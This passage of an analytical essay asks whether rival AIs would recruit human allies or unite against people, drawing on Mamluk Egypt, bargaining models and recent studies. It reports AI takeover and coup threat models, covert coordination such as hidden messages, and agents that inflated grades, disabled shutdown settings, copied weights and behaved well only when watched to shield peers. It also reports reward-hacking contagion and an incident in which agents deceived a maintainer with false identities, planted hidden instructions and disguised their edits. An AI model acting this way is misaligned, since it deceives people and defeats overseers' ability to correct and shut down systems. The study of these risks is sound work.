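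AI factions might therefore form among models descended from the same one. Copies of one model would resemble the mamluks of one master, who had the same training and owed each other loyalty. This would make a single camp of all AIs less likely, but it could produce a few very large camps. It is hard to guess how united a common origin would make them, since the Qazdaglis belonged to one household and still exiled one another.

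### Would they fight?

Conflicting aims seldom lead to war, because war destroys some of what the parties are fighting over. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* starts from a standard model of this problem. According to its introduction, the paper was partly inspired by an online discussion between Barnett and another writer, Wei Dai.

In the model, two sides want a pot of resources worth 1. If each has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the pot, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, from fighting. Any division that gives both sides more than 0.4 is better for both than war, so they ought to be able to agree on one.

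The bargain can fail if the sides disagree about their chances. If both believe they have a 70 percent chance of victory, each expects 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, from war. Together they want 1.12, more than the whole pot. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common between people and AIs, because AI abilities are hard to measure and there is no record of earlier wars to learn from.

A bargain can also fail because one side is becoming stronger. The weaker side knows that its rival will want better terms later, so it may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. AI systems could improve quickly and in sudden jumps, which would leave little time to adjust. Enemies often limit a war by stopping at an obvious line, such as a coast or the first use of nuclear weapons, but people and AIs might not recognise the same lines.

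Goldstein treats AI and humanity as the two sides, but most of these causes could also apply between AIs. Two systems that improved at different speeds would have the same trouble trusting a bargain, although they might be better than people at judging each other's strength. Goldstein also allows that the AI side could be anything from one system to a union of many different ones, or a loosely organised party in a civil war. His model gives good reasons to fear a war, but it cannot show that the war would set AIs against people, because he assumed those two sides.

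The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* addresses the case closer to Barnett's and warns of a catastrophic failure of bargaining between several AI systems, or between joint systems of AIs and people. Aligning the systems would not be enough to prevent this, because AIs that faithfully served different governments could still go to war with each other. The article proposes that developers build either separate systems that can avoid damaging conflict with each other or a single joint system.

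### The case for an alliance against people

The most serious objection to Barnett's prediction is that AIs, even as rivals, would first ally with each other against people. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (December 2023) makes this argument at length. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, and the essay assumes that such systems will soon become far more capable than people.

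The essay imagines a tribe whose land two industrial nations want to colonise. The nations hate each other, so a clever member of the tribe offers to help one of them trap the other. But the nations meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe, and they understand each other much better. Each uses news of the offer to gain some advantage in its other negotiations. The plot becomes common knowledge, the second nation makes a better offer, and the two agree to cheat the tribe. On this view, strong parties that dislike each other can still exploit a weak one, as long as they negotiate with each other faster than it can negotiate with either of them.

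AIs might also have more exotic advantages, such as the ability to hide messages in ordinary text. Very good reasoners might think so much alike that each could predict the others' actions without communicating. AIs might inspect one another's code, or build a successor that combined all their aims and give it their resources. People could not join such a pact because they could not check what they were agreeing to.

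A commenter on the essay replied that colonial history was mostly the opposite, with colonisers fighting each other all over the world and tribes taking sides. The Cherokee did much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, probably partly because of their choice of allies. The essay's author asked how often colonised peoples ended up better off by playing both sides. That is a fair question about how the allies fared, but the colonisers were still divided.

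The history of Cairo also fits poorly with the essay's argument. The Faqari and Qasimi leaders lived in the same city and sat on the same council, so they could talk to each other far more easily than to a chief in Upper Egypt. They still brought in tribes to kill each other. Easy communication made deals possible and sometimes helped the factions act together, as when beys from both protected the pilgrimage against Bedouin raiders, but it gave them no reason to keep a deal.

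### The coin toss

A similar dispute arose in the comments on an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler, who thinks people could use many highly capable AI systems without the systems conspiring against them. His opponent asked readers to imagine twenty entities much cleverer than people. If all twenty would gain by cooperating, it seemed foolish to him to expect people to set them against each other.

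A simple calculation supports the opponent. Suppose two AIs each value controlling the future at 1 and every other outcome at 0. If people shut both AIs down, each gets 0. If the AIs remove the people and then toss a coin for control, each has an expected value of one half. They should therefore cooperate, even though only one can win.

The result would be different if the AIs' aims were exact opposites, so that whatever one gained the other lost. Winning would then be worth 1, losing −1, and a shutdown 0 to both. The coin toss would also be worth 0 on average, so neither AI would gain by joining the other. But few pairs of AIs are likely to be completely opposed.

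Another commenter pointed out that the calculation leaves out a possible alliance. To a misaligned AI, people are just one more party with different aims, so one AI could join them against the other AI and then toss a coin with them instead. If the three parties were about equally strong, any two could beat the third, and each partnership would offer the same 50% chance of winning. The calculation shows why an AI might want an ally, but not why the ally should be another AI. Predicting a war of AIs against people requires a further assumption about how AIs differ from people, such as that they are better at reading each other's intentions.

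The same commenter thought some differences would favour mixed alliances. AIs that were at least partly aligned with people would have a natural reason to work with each other and with people. The rest might then form an alliance of convenience against them, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War.

### Informers and betrayal

A conspiracy of AIs would also be vulnerable to informers. If one AI in twenty revealed the plot, people might shut down the other nineteen and reward the informer. The reward need not be enormous if the AI has little use for resources beyond a certain amount, and a few people could offer it without waiting for all of humanity to agree. People may even be more reliable partners than other AIs, since people have courts and contracts, while an AI that is plotting to seize power has already shown its partners that it will lie and break agreements. Revolutionaries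 often turn on each other for much the same reason.

This hopeful picture has several problems. People might never make the offer, or might be unable to tell an honest informer from an AI falsely accusing its rivals. A few officials could promise an AI legal rights, but a later government could take them away. An AI that wanted a very large share of the world's resources would probably get a better offer from other conspirators. The conspirators might also arrange for each of them to keep some weapon or resource after the takeover, so that they did not have to rely on promises.

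In one proposed example, two AIs cooperate until they have beaten humanity, and each then has a 50 percent chance of winning the final struggle between them. If one betrays the other by attacking early while the other waits, the attacker's chance rises to 51 percent and the victim's falls to 10 percent. If both attack early, each has a 20 percent chance. Attacking early improves an AI's chance from 50 to 51 percent if the other waits, and from 10 to 20 percent if the other attacks. Both therefore attack early, and end up much worse off than if both had waited.

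A pact can collapse with these numbers, but little might be needed to hold it together, because the gain from betrayal is only one percentage point. A small risk that the partner would notice the preparations and strike back could easily outweigh that gain, and the risk might be quite large if the AIs could inspect each other. The temptation was much greater in Cairo, where a successful betrayal could bring the victim's offices and tax farms.

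Some software designers doubt that AIs could conspire at all. A system might assess a hospital patient, lose all record of the case, and then check the structure of a building without knowing who had asked or whether anyone was watching. This would make conspiracy much harder, but only for systems built that way. Developers already let some AIs work for long periods and direct other AIs.

### What people would have to offer

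A bey looked for allies because he could not collect his taxes, raise an army or obtain a legal order by himself. AI systems also depend on people, but for different things, and some of that dependence may be temporary.

| Need | Where a bey turned | Where an AI system turns now | What could replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and supplies | Peasants and tribes on his tax farms | Chip makers, power companies and data-centre staff | Automated factories and power plants |
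| Force and physical work | Mamluks, soldiers and tribal horsemen | People, with some robots | Large numbers of capable robots |
| New followers | Slave dealers and hired men | Developers who train and run AIs | AIs that train and copy other AIs |
| Legal title | The governor and the sultan | Courts, banks and human owners | Rules that AIs enforce among themselves |

At present, the needs in the third column are at least as pressing as the bey's. An AI stops at once without electricity, while a bey without his taxes could live for some time on his savings. People could also live without computers, as they did for thousands of years, though giving them up now would do terrible harm. That gives people a power over AIs that the Bedouin never had over the beys.

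The biggest difference, shown in the last column, is that AIs could come to need people much less over time. Beys still needed peasants to grow grain in 1770, as they had in 1630, and could replace one tribe with another but not with a machine. Robots and automated factories could eventually do most of what people now do for AIs, and competition gives companies and governments a reason to introduce them. States and economies have served people partly because they needed people to function. If production and war no longer required people, that protection would weaken even if nobody set out to remove it.

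If AIs relied on human property law to keep the peace among themselves, each would have some reason to uphold it, and human owners would benefit. People might then be able to live off their property long after their work had lost its value. The opposing view is that AIs would have no use for human courts if they could write binding agreements with each other or build a common successor that combined their aims.

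The Egyptian case gives some support to the idea that an official title can still carry weight after its holder has lost military power, since both factions kept seeking orders from governors who had few soldiers. An AI faction might likewise value a government's approval, as long as enough people and AIs still responded to it. But the governors were still removed despite their titles.

One thought experiment shows how legal ownership could stop giving the owners power. In 1500, the people of Atlantis, an island defended by cliffs on every side, discover Europe's trade goods. They buy European slaves and hire European craftsmen, but their religion forbids them to learn a foreign language or understand how the new machines work. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them by a hundred to one and run the whole economy. The Atlanteans still own the island under their own law, but they seem unlikely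 to still rule it, and rival groups of Europeans seem unlikely to keep bidding for their support.

The island example may exaggerate the problem, since it assumes that people could not understand or direct anything important that AIs do. But it shows where Barnett's argument is weakest. Rival AIs would have good reasons to recruit people while they needed them, and nobody knows how long that would be.

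### Would people take different sides?

An AI takeover would be bad for almost everyone, so people might unite against it once they saw it coming. Civil wars are different because many of those involved hope to gain. On this view, governments would already have agreed to refuse by the time an AI first asked one for help.

People do not have a good record of cooperating on global problems, even when most of them would benefit. They might also disagree about which AI was dangerous. If each AI faction had human partners, those partners could sincerely describe their own AI as a defence against the dangerous one. A clever AI could encourage this view with promises it did not intend to keep. People might then join a war against another country's AI, even if they would never join one against humanity.

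A few people might even join openly. Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control* describes a paper of scenarios written for Britain's AI summit in 2023. In one scenario, people, perhaps terrorists or "AI sympathizers", give an AI the goal of preserving itself, and it breaks free of its restraints. This is only a scenario, but it would take very few sympathisers.

Barnett's conclusion depends heavily on how many people an AI would recruit. An AI might need only some engineers in a data centre and a minister who could sign an order, and it would then have little reason to win over anyone else. If the rest of humanity opposed it, the conflict would still be between people and an AI. The main dividing line would run elsewhere only if large groups of people, such as states and armies, fought on both sides.

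Suppose an AI has a 1 percent chance of defeating humanity today and no AI rivals. Its chance of defeating humanity doubles every year, while the number of AIs in the contest grows by half. If the AIs then have equal chances of winning the struggle among themselves, its overall chance after three years is 8 percent divided by about 3.4, or roughly 2.4 percent, so it does better to wait. If its chance of defeating humanity instead grows by half each year and the number of AIs doubles, its overall chance falls to about 0.4 percent, and it does better to attack at once. This calculation leaves out how early attacks could affect people's reactions.

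A weak AI that expects stronger rivals may act early and fail, perhaps in public. It would also have the most to gain from human help, much as Kalyvas expects the losers in a local dispute to call in outsiders first. A series of failed attacks might frighten people into cooperating with each other, but it might also lead them to rely on whichever AI helped stop the last one.

### After the victory

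Human allies could still lose everything if their side won. An AI's power may grow quickly, while its human partners' probably would not. After a victory they might be a burden to it, and the next coalition could form without them. They would also be a handicap during the fighting if their AI had to protect their cities while its enemy had no such duty. Some who expect AI factions to recruit people therefore think such alliances would last only until one faction won or the factions made peace.

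An AI that pulled far ahead of the others would no longer need a weak partner, as in the model of expulsions. The Bedouin chiefs similarly found that they were no longer needed once the Qazdaglis ruled Cairo without a rival. The rapid growth that Goldstein fears would make an AI's promises hard to believe, because the AI could soon stop needing the partner it made them to.

This objection is about how the alliance ends, so it doesn't undermine Barnett's prediction about the two camps. The Zayidiyya fought for the Qasimis regardless of what they could expect afterwards. But the objection does make his prediction much less reassuring. Competition between AIs might give people time to react before one AI became dominant, but it would help them less if the AIs fought a destructive war around them, just as human wars have rarely done animals much good, whichever side won.

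### The coup of 1250

Reed and Khan drew the opposite lesson from Egyptian history in a 2025 essay about an earlier generation of mamluks. The essay is partly a joke at the expense of people who worry about AI, but the comparison is serious.

Al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt in the 1240s, did not trust his relatives. He bought about a thousand Turkic boys and housed them on an island in the Nile, where they trained as mamluks, slave soldiers loyal to him. In 1249 King Louis IX of France invaded Egypt. The sultan died during the war. His widow, a former slave, concealed his death and ran the state with the help of the mamluk commanders. The mamluks defeated the invaders and captured Louis.

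The sultan's son Turanshah then arrived to take the throne and threatened to purge the senior mamluks. They killed him on 2 May 1250. Mamluk sultans ruled until the Ottoman conquest 267 years later. Reed and Khan stress that the mamluks also took control of buying and training new mamluks, so they could renew their ranks without a master. Reed and Khan compare this to AI systems that could maintain and copy themselves without human help.

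In this case the main conflict was between a ruler and the armed servants he had created. The mamluks acted together when Turanshah threatened all their leaders, as the beys did against Musa Pasha in 1631. Many AIs might likewise unite if people tried to shut them all down. A threat to one AI would give the others much less reason to act, and its rivals might even welcome it.

The mamluks did not stay united. By Reed and Khan's count, Egypt had 47 sultans in those 267 years, an average of 5.7 years each, and each brought in his own men. The mamluks also needed outsiders to make their rule look lawful. They put the old sultan's widow on the throne, then named a ten-year-old boy from his family as sultan, and later kept caliphs who held the title but did not govern. So even this coup fits part of Barnett's argument, because the winners divided and looked for help from people who had something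 they lacked.

The mamluks' alliance was brief, but their example is still bad news for anyone who hopes that rivalry between AIs will protect people. They had to act together only long enough to kill one man and take over his state. Their later quarrels did not help his family, which never got Egypt back. If AIs could defeat people quickly, a later split between the AIs would make little difference to the people they had defeated.

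Reed and Khan end more optimistically, pointing out that the mamluks turned back the Mongols and made Cairo one of the richest cities in the world. They call this failure of alignment a "civilizational upgrade". The comparison with AI is weakest here, because the mamluks still needed Egypt's peasants to feed them and its craftsmen to build for them. AIs that could do without people would not have this reason to let them prosper.

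### People who recruit AIs

In all of these cases the AIs look for human followers, but a president, general or company head could also use AI systems to seize power. This is usually called an AI-enabled coup, and it may be the nearer danger.

Even dictators today need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to obey. AI systems loyal to one person could replace many of them. The loyalty might be open, as with military robots that take orders only from the head of state, or it might be secret. In one fictional scenario set in 2030, the head of a government AI project has his systems make every later generation secretly loyal to him. The armed forces adopt these systems without discovering the loyalty, and combat robots eventually surround the White House on his orders. A small group might also seize power by keeping the most capable AI for itself and using it to plan a coup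 or design weapons.

*Extreme power concentration*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that some of the same dynamics that could help misaligned AIs take power could also help the people who control AIs do so. For example, replacing human workers with AIs removes people who might have refused to take part. The warning signs could look similar in both cases, and so could the makeup of the two sides in the fighting. If two generals fought each other with AI armies, each side would include both humans and AIs, but the quarrel would be between humans, so it would not confirm Barnett's prediction that AIs will have conflicts of their own with people split between them.

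The difference is whose aims the alliance serves and which partner can dismiss the other, and both can change. The Bilifyas, for example, ended up as junior partners of their own bodyguard's household. A ruler who depended on AI systems for his army, information and advice might give orders for years without knowing whether the AIs would obey one they had reason to refuse.

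## How present AI systems treat each other and people

Barnett's prediction is about future wars, but researchers can already observe how AI systems treat each other and people. Most of the evidence comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots, and from agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a code editor to carry out tasks over many steps.

Favouring, copying and enlisting are different kinds of behaviour. An AI favours other AIs when it treats them better than it would treat people in the same position. It copies another AI when it adopts that system's behaviour, whether or not this helps either of them. It enlists a person when it uses payment, persuasion or deceit to get them to act for its ends. In Ottoman Egypt, Uthman al-Qazdagli favoured fellow Janissaries when he stopped their execution in 1726. Mehmed Bey copied Ali Bey's show of force below the Citadel,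 and Abu Shanab enlisted the Zayidiyya before he went to Giza.

An AI that favoured all AIs over all people would fit naturally into a single AI camp, the opposite of what Barnett expects. For factions to form, AIs must prefer some AIs to others, and for those factions to include people, at least some AIs must side with people against another AI.

### A taste for machine-written prose

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested in *AI–AI bias* whether language models prefer things described by a language model. They collected 109 products from a shopping site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a description written by a person. Five models wrote new descriptions, and then the same models chose between the two versions, for example by recommending one of two products. The researchers showed each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick the first option.

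The researchers also asked people to choose, without telling them which text came from a machine. If the machine-written descriptions were simply better, people should have chosen them as often as the models did. The table shows how often people and models chose the machine-written version when it came from one of two OpenAI models.

| Item | Writer | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
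| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The gap is very large for products and disappears for one set of films. The human figures are rough because they come from only 13 research assistants, about six for each kind of item. The models are also old now. Nobody told the models who had written what, so they were reacting to style, which is hard to call loyalty but could still harm people who write their own advertisements or applications.

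The same data can also show whether a model prefers its own prose to another model's, a question closer to factions. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid choices. For products, the models chose their own text over the human version 78.8 percent of the time and other models' text over the human version 77.5 percent of the time. Across all three kinds of item, the own-model advantage was 1.9 percentage points, small enough to be chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected an advantage of five points, but it might have missed one of two or three.

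An earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024) did find that models strongly preferred their own text, and preferred text from the same family of models nearly as strongly. But those models were choosing between passages that answered a question. As Żatuchin points out, a passage written by a model repeats what that model already believes, so each model may have chosen its own passage because it agreed with the content.

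On this evidence, models prefer machine-written prose and do not split into camps by maker. That would count against Barnett if such preferences decided alliances. But choosing a product description requires no sacrifice from the model and doesn't benefit the AI that wrote it, so the choice is a poor guide to what either would do in a conflict.

Models also seem to overrate AI as a subject. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked models to estimate salaries. The estimates rose by about 10 percent when only the job title was changed, from an ordinary one to a closely matched one related to AI. This matters to a student asking for career advice, but it has no bearing on factions, because a person or a machine can think highly of AI jobs without taking any AI's side.

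### Sharing points between groups

A better test would give AIs groups of their own. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, adapted an experiment in which people favour their own group even when they are assigned to it at random. They randomly divided 64 agents into two groups and asked each agent to share points between two others by choosing one of 13 options. In one version, the first option gave 18 points to one recipient and 6 to the other, while the seventh gave each 12.

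When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents chose close to the middle, averaging about 6.9. When one recipient was from the agent's own group and the other from the rival group, the average fell to 4.2, or roughly 15 points for the agent's own group and 9 for the rival. The bias was greatest in a version where helping one's own group took relatively few points from the other.

The researchers then told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, and the bias vanished, with the agents again choosing close to the middle. This restraint depended on what the agents believed. When the researchers planted a false belief that the other group's members were not human, the agents began to disadvantage that group again.

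This is the most direct evidence so far that AIs could divide into sides, because the agents discriminated against other AIs based on a meaningless label. It is also evidence against the idea that AIs naturally unite against people. However, the points had no value, and no real human received them. An agent that treats a stranger fairly also wouldn't necessarily help him in a fight.

Other models are less consistent about people. *ABHBench* (2026) casts models as androids in dilemmas where they must choose between human and android interests. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, put the human first every time in two of the scenarios but only 38 percent of the time in a third. Because its choices varied so much with the scenario, they are weak evidence of a settled allegiance to either side.

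### Protecting other AIs from shutdown

In the spring of 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Yujin Potter and Dawn Song, reported that AI agents sometimes protected other agents from being shut down. The researchers asked one agent to assess another, or to clear a server that held the other's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In one task, an agent had to grade a year of accounts that showed steady losses. The company's rules called for a C, which meant the agent under review would be shut down.

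Some agents gave a better grade than the rules allowed. In other tasks, they switched off the setting that enforced shutdowns or copied the weights to a safe server. Some behaved properly only when they thought someone was watching. Others openly refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. Refusing also interferes with human control, but at least people know about it.

It is unclear why the models did this. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' suggestions, which include a general aversion to harming other agents and "something resembling AI solidarity". Such solidarity would count against Barnett's argument. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that critics suspected the models might have recognised that they were in a simulation. Potter replied that the team had never claimed the models had a genuine motive to protect their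 peers.

A second team repeated the experiment with five of the models and found the same general pattern. Agents tilted their assessments in a partner's favour, especially when the records described a partner they had worked with successfully. The size of the effect was much less reliable. One model's results differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points, and the Berkeley researchers also got different figures when they reran that model.

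The second team then replaced the AI under review with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across the four models they tested, the agents protected the employee about as much as they had protected the AI, so solidarity among AIs is a doubtful explanation. In one model family, the behaviour also became less common in larger models, though unevenly, so it may not grow with ability.

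Loyalty to a partner with a good record, human or AI, looks more like the tie between members of a household than like membership in a camp of all AIs. Such loyalty would suit a faction of humans and AIs quite well. But a faction also opposes rivals, and the agents who protected a colleague from a bad review were acting against a rule rather than a rival.

Agents have also helped each other outside such tests. In 2026 some of OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had set up a message board without permission and took unauthorised actions to help one another. All of them belonged to OpenAI, so the episode doesn't show whether they would have helped another company's agents or turned against them.

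### How cheating spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School studied copying on a much larger scale, running 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid wrote down the design and predictions of each experiment beforehand. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, while a cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

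When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents read the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

When agents saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94 percent of them cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of these cheats in the record copied it.

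Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

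Several details suggest that this was not group loyalty. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat, it made no difference whether the cheat came from an accepted teammate or from nobody in particular. A message from the cheater recommending the trick to the team also had no effect. The word "accepted" and seeing a working method influenced the agents far more. They did nothing for the teammate they copied, and no other team stood to lose.

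The habit of cheating was also fairly easy to break. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of the others. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

The results matter for factions indirectly, because they bear on whether AIs will have different aims. Copying could make agents that share a workspace behave like each other and unlike agents elsewhere, even if different companies built them. Groups might then form more among agents that work together than among agents from the same company. This is a guess, since Vaid measured behavior on one kind of task and did not test whether agents with a shared habit would defend each other.

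Models also differed in how readily they copied cheats. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 9 to 86 percent. But Hu and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used a single OpenAI model in the first 14 experiments.

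Informers could break up a conspiracy of AIs, and there is some evidence that some AIs will inform on others, at least about small things. When the record did not label the cheat, a warning from an honest agent in the team's chat cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of the agents cheated despite the warning. Paglieri and colleagues (2026) also observed agents that reported a cheat to the rest of their group but had no means of stopping it. These results suggest that informing is of little use if it comes late or reaches only those who cannot act on it.

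### Pressing people into service

The best-documented attempt by an AI to enlist people occurred in July 2026, during a computer security exercise run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI discovered it after noticing unusual data leaving its systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it set the same challenge 122 times, using seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

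In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and created several false identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. After someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

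The agent wanted something that only a person could give, much as a bey wanted the governor's order. This supports the premise that people have things AIs need. But a bey and a governor knew they were making a bargain, whereas the maintainer did not know whom he was dealing with. An AI that can deceive people into helping it does not need them to be divided or to choose a side, so deceit is an easier way to get help than an alliance. It failed in this case because one person was careful.

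The agents in the exercise tried to use other AIs as well. One planted hidden instructions where it expected automated systems to read and obey them. Another left public messages offering to cooperate with agents working on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found the accounts and used them. The agents seem to have sought help from, or tried to deceive, whichever people or AIs were useful for the task.

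AISI ran the agents under unusual conditions, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also explains. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. AISI could not be sure when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

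Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that the deception came from the agent's persistence with a hard task. The faulty instructions do not fully explain it, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI could not yet say how likely such behaviour would be in other settings.

The agent was trying to solve a puzzle that people had set it, and no rival AI was involved. Its conduct shows that an AI may seek human help without permission for ordinary ends, but not whether an AI would seek such help against another AI.

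### A choice between two allies

None of these experiments let an AI choose between an AI ally and a human ally against a rival AI, which is the choice that matters most to Barnett's prediction. The Berkeley researchers have since come close by testing a forced choice between an AI peer and a human partner, but that is a different problem because there was no rival to defeat.

The missing experiment could be a simple game. Suppose an AI player has 30 units of strength and a rival AI has 40. Two possible allies, an AI and a person, have 15 units each. The player may choose one of them, and the other sits out. Either ally would bring the player's side to 45, enough to beat the rival and win 100 points.

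At first, each possible ally asks for 30 of the points. If the player chooses the person and the AI about equally often, it has no preference. If it nearly always chooses the AI, the experimenters can lower the number of points the person asks for until the choices are even. If that happens when the person asks for 20, the player is giving up 10 points to have an AI partner.

In this version, the two allies should send identical messages and differ only in whether they are labelled "AI" or "person", so that neither could be preferred for negotiating better. In a second version, real people and AIs would bargain freely. This would test the argument for an alliance against humanity, which depends on AIs understanding each other better and negotiating faster than people can. A preference for AIs that appeared only in the second version would support that argument, while one that appeared in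 both would look more like favouritism.

The experimenters should also vary whether the AI ally is a copy of the player, a copy of the rival or an unrelated system. If players reliably joined their own copies, factions would probably form along model lines. Barnett's mixed camps would look more likely if players often chose a person over another AI on equal terms. Because the experimenters would have created the quarrel, the game could test how AIs choose allies but not whether they would quarrel on their own.

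After the victory, the player should have a chance to break its promise and keep all 100 points. In the model of expulsions, neither ally should accept the offer, because the player would hold 30 of the remaining 45 units and could expel its partner. Real players might trust each other anyway. The experiment could test whether the AI cheats human partners more often than AI ones, and whether people who have seen it cheat would still join it in the next round.
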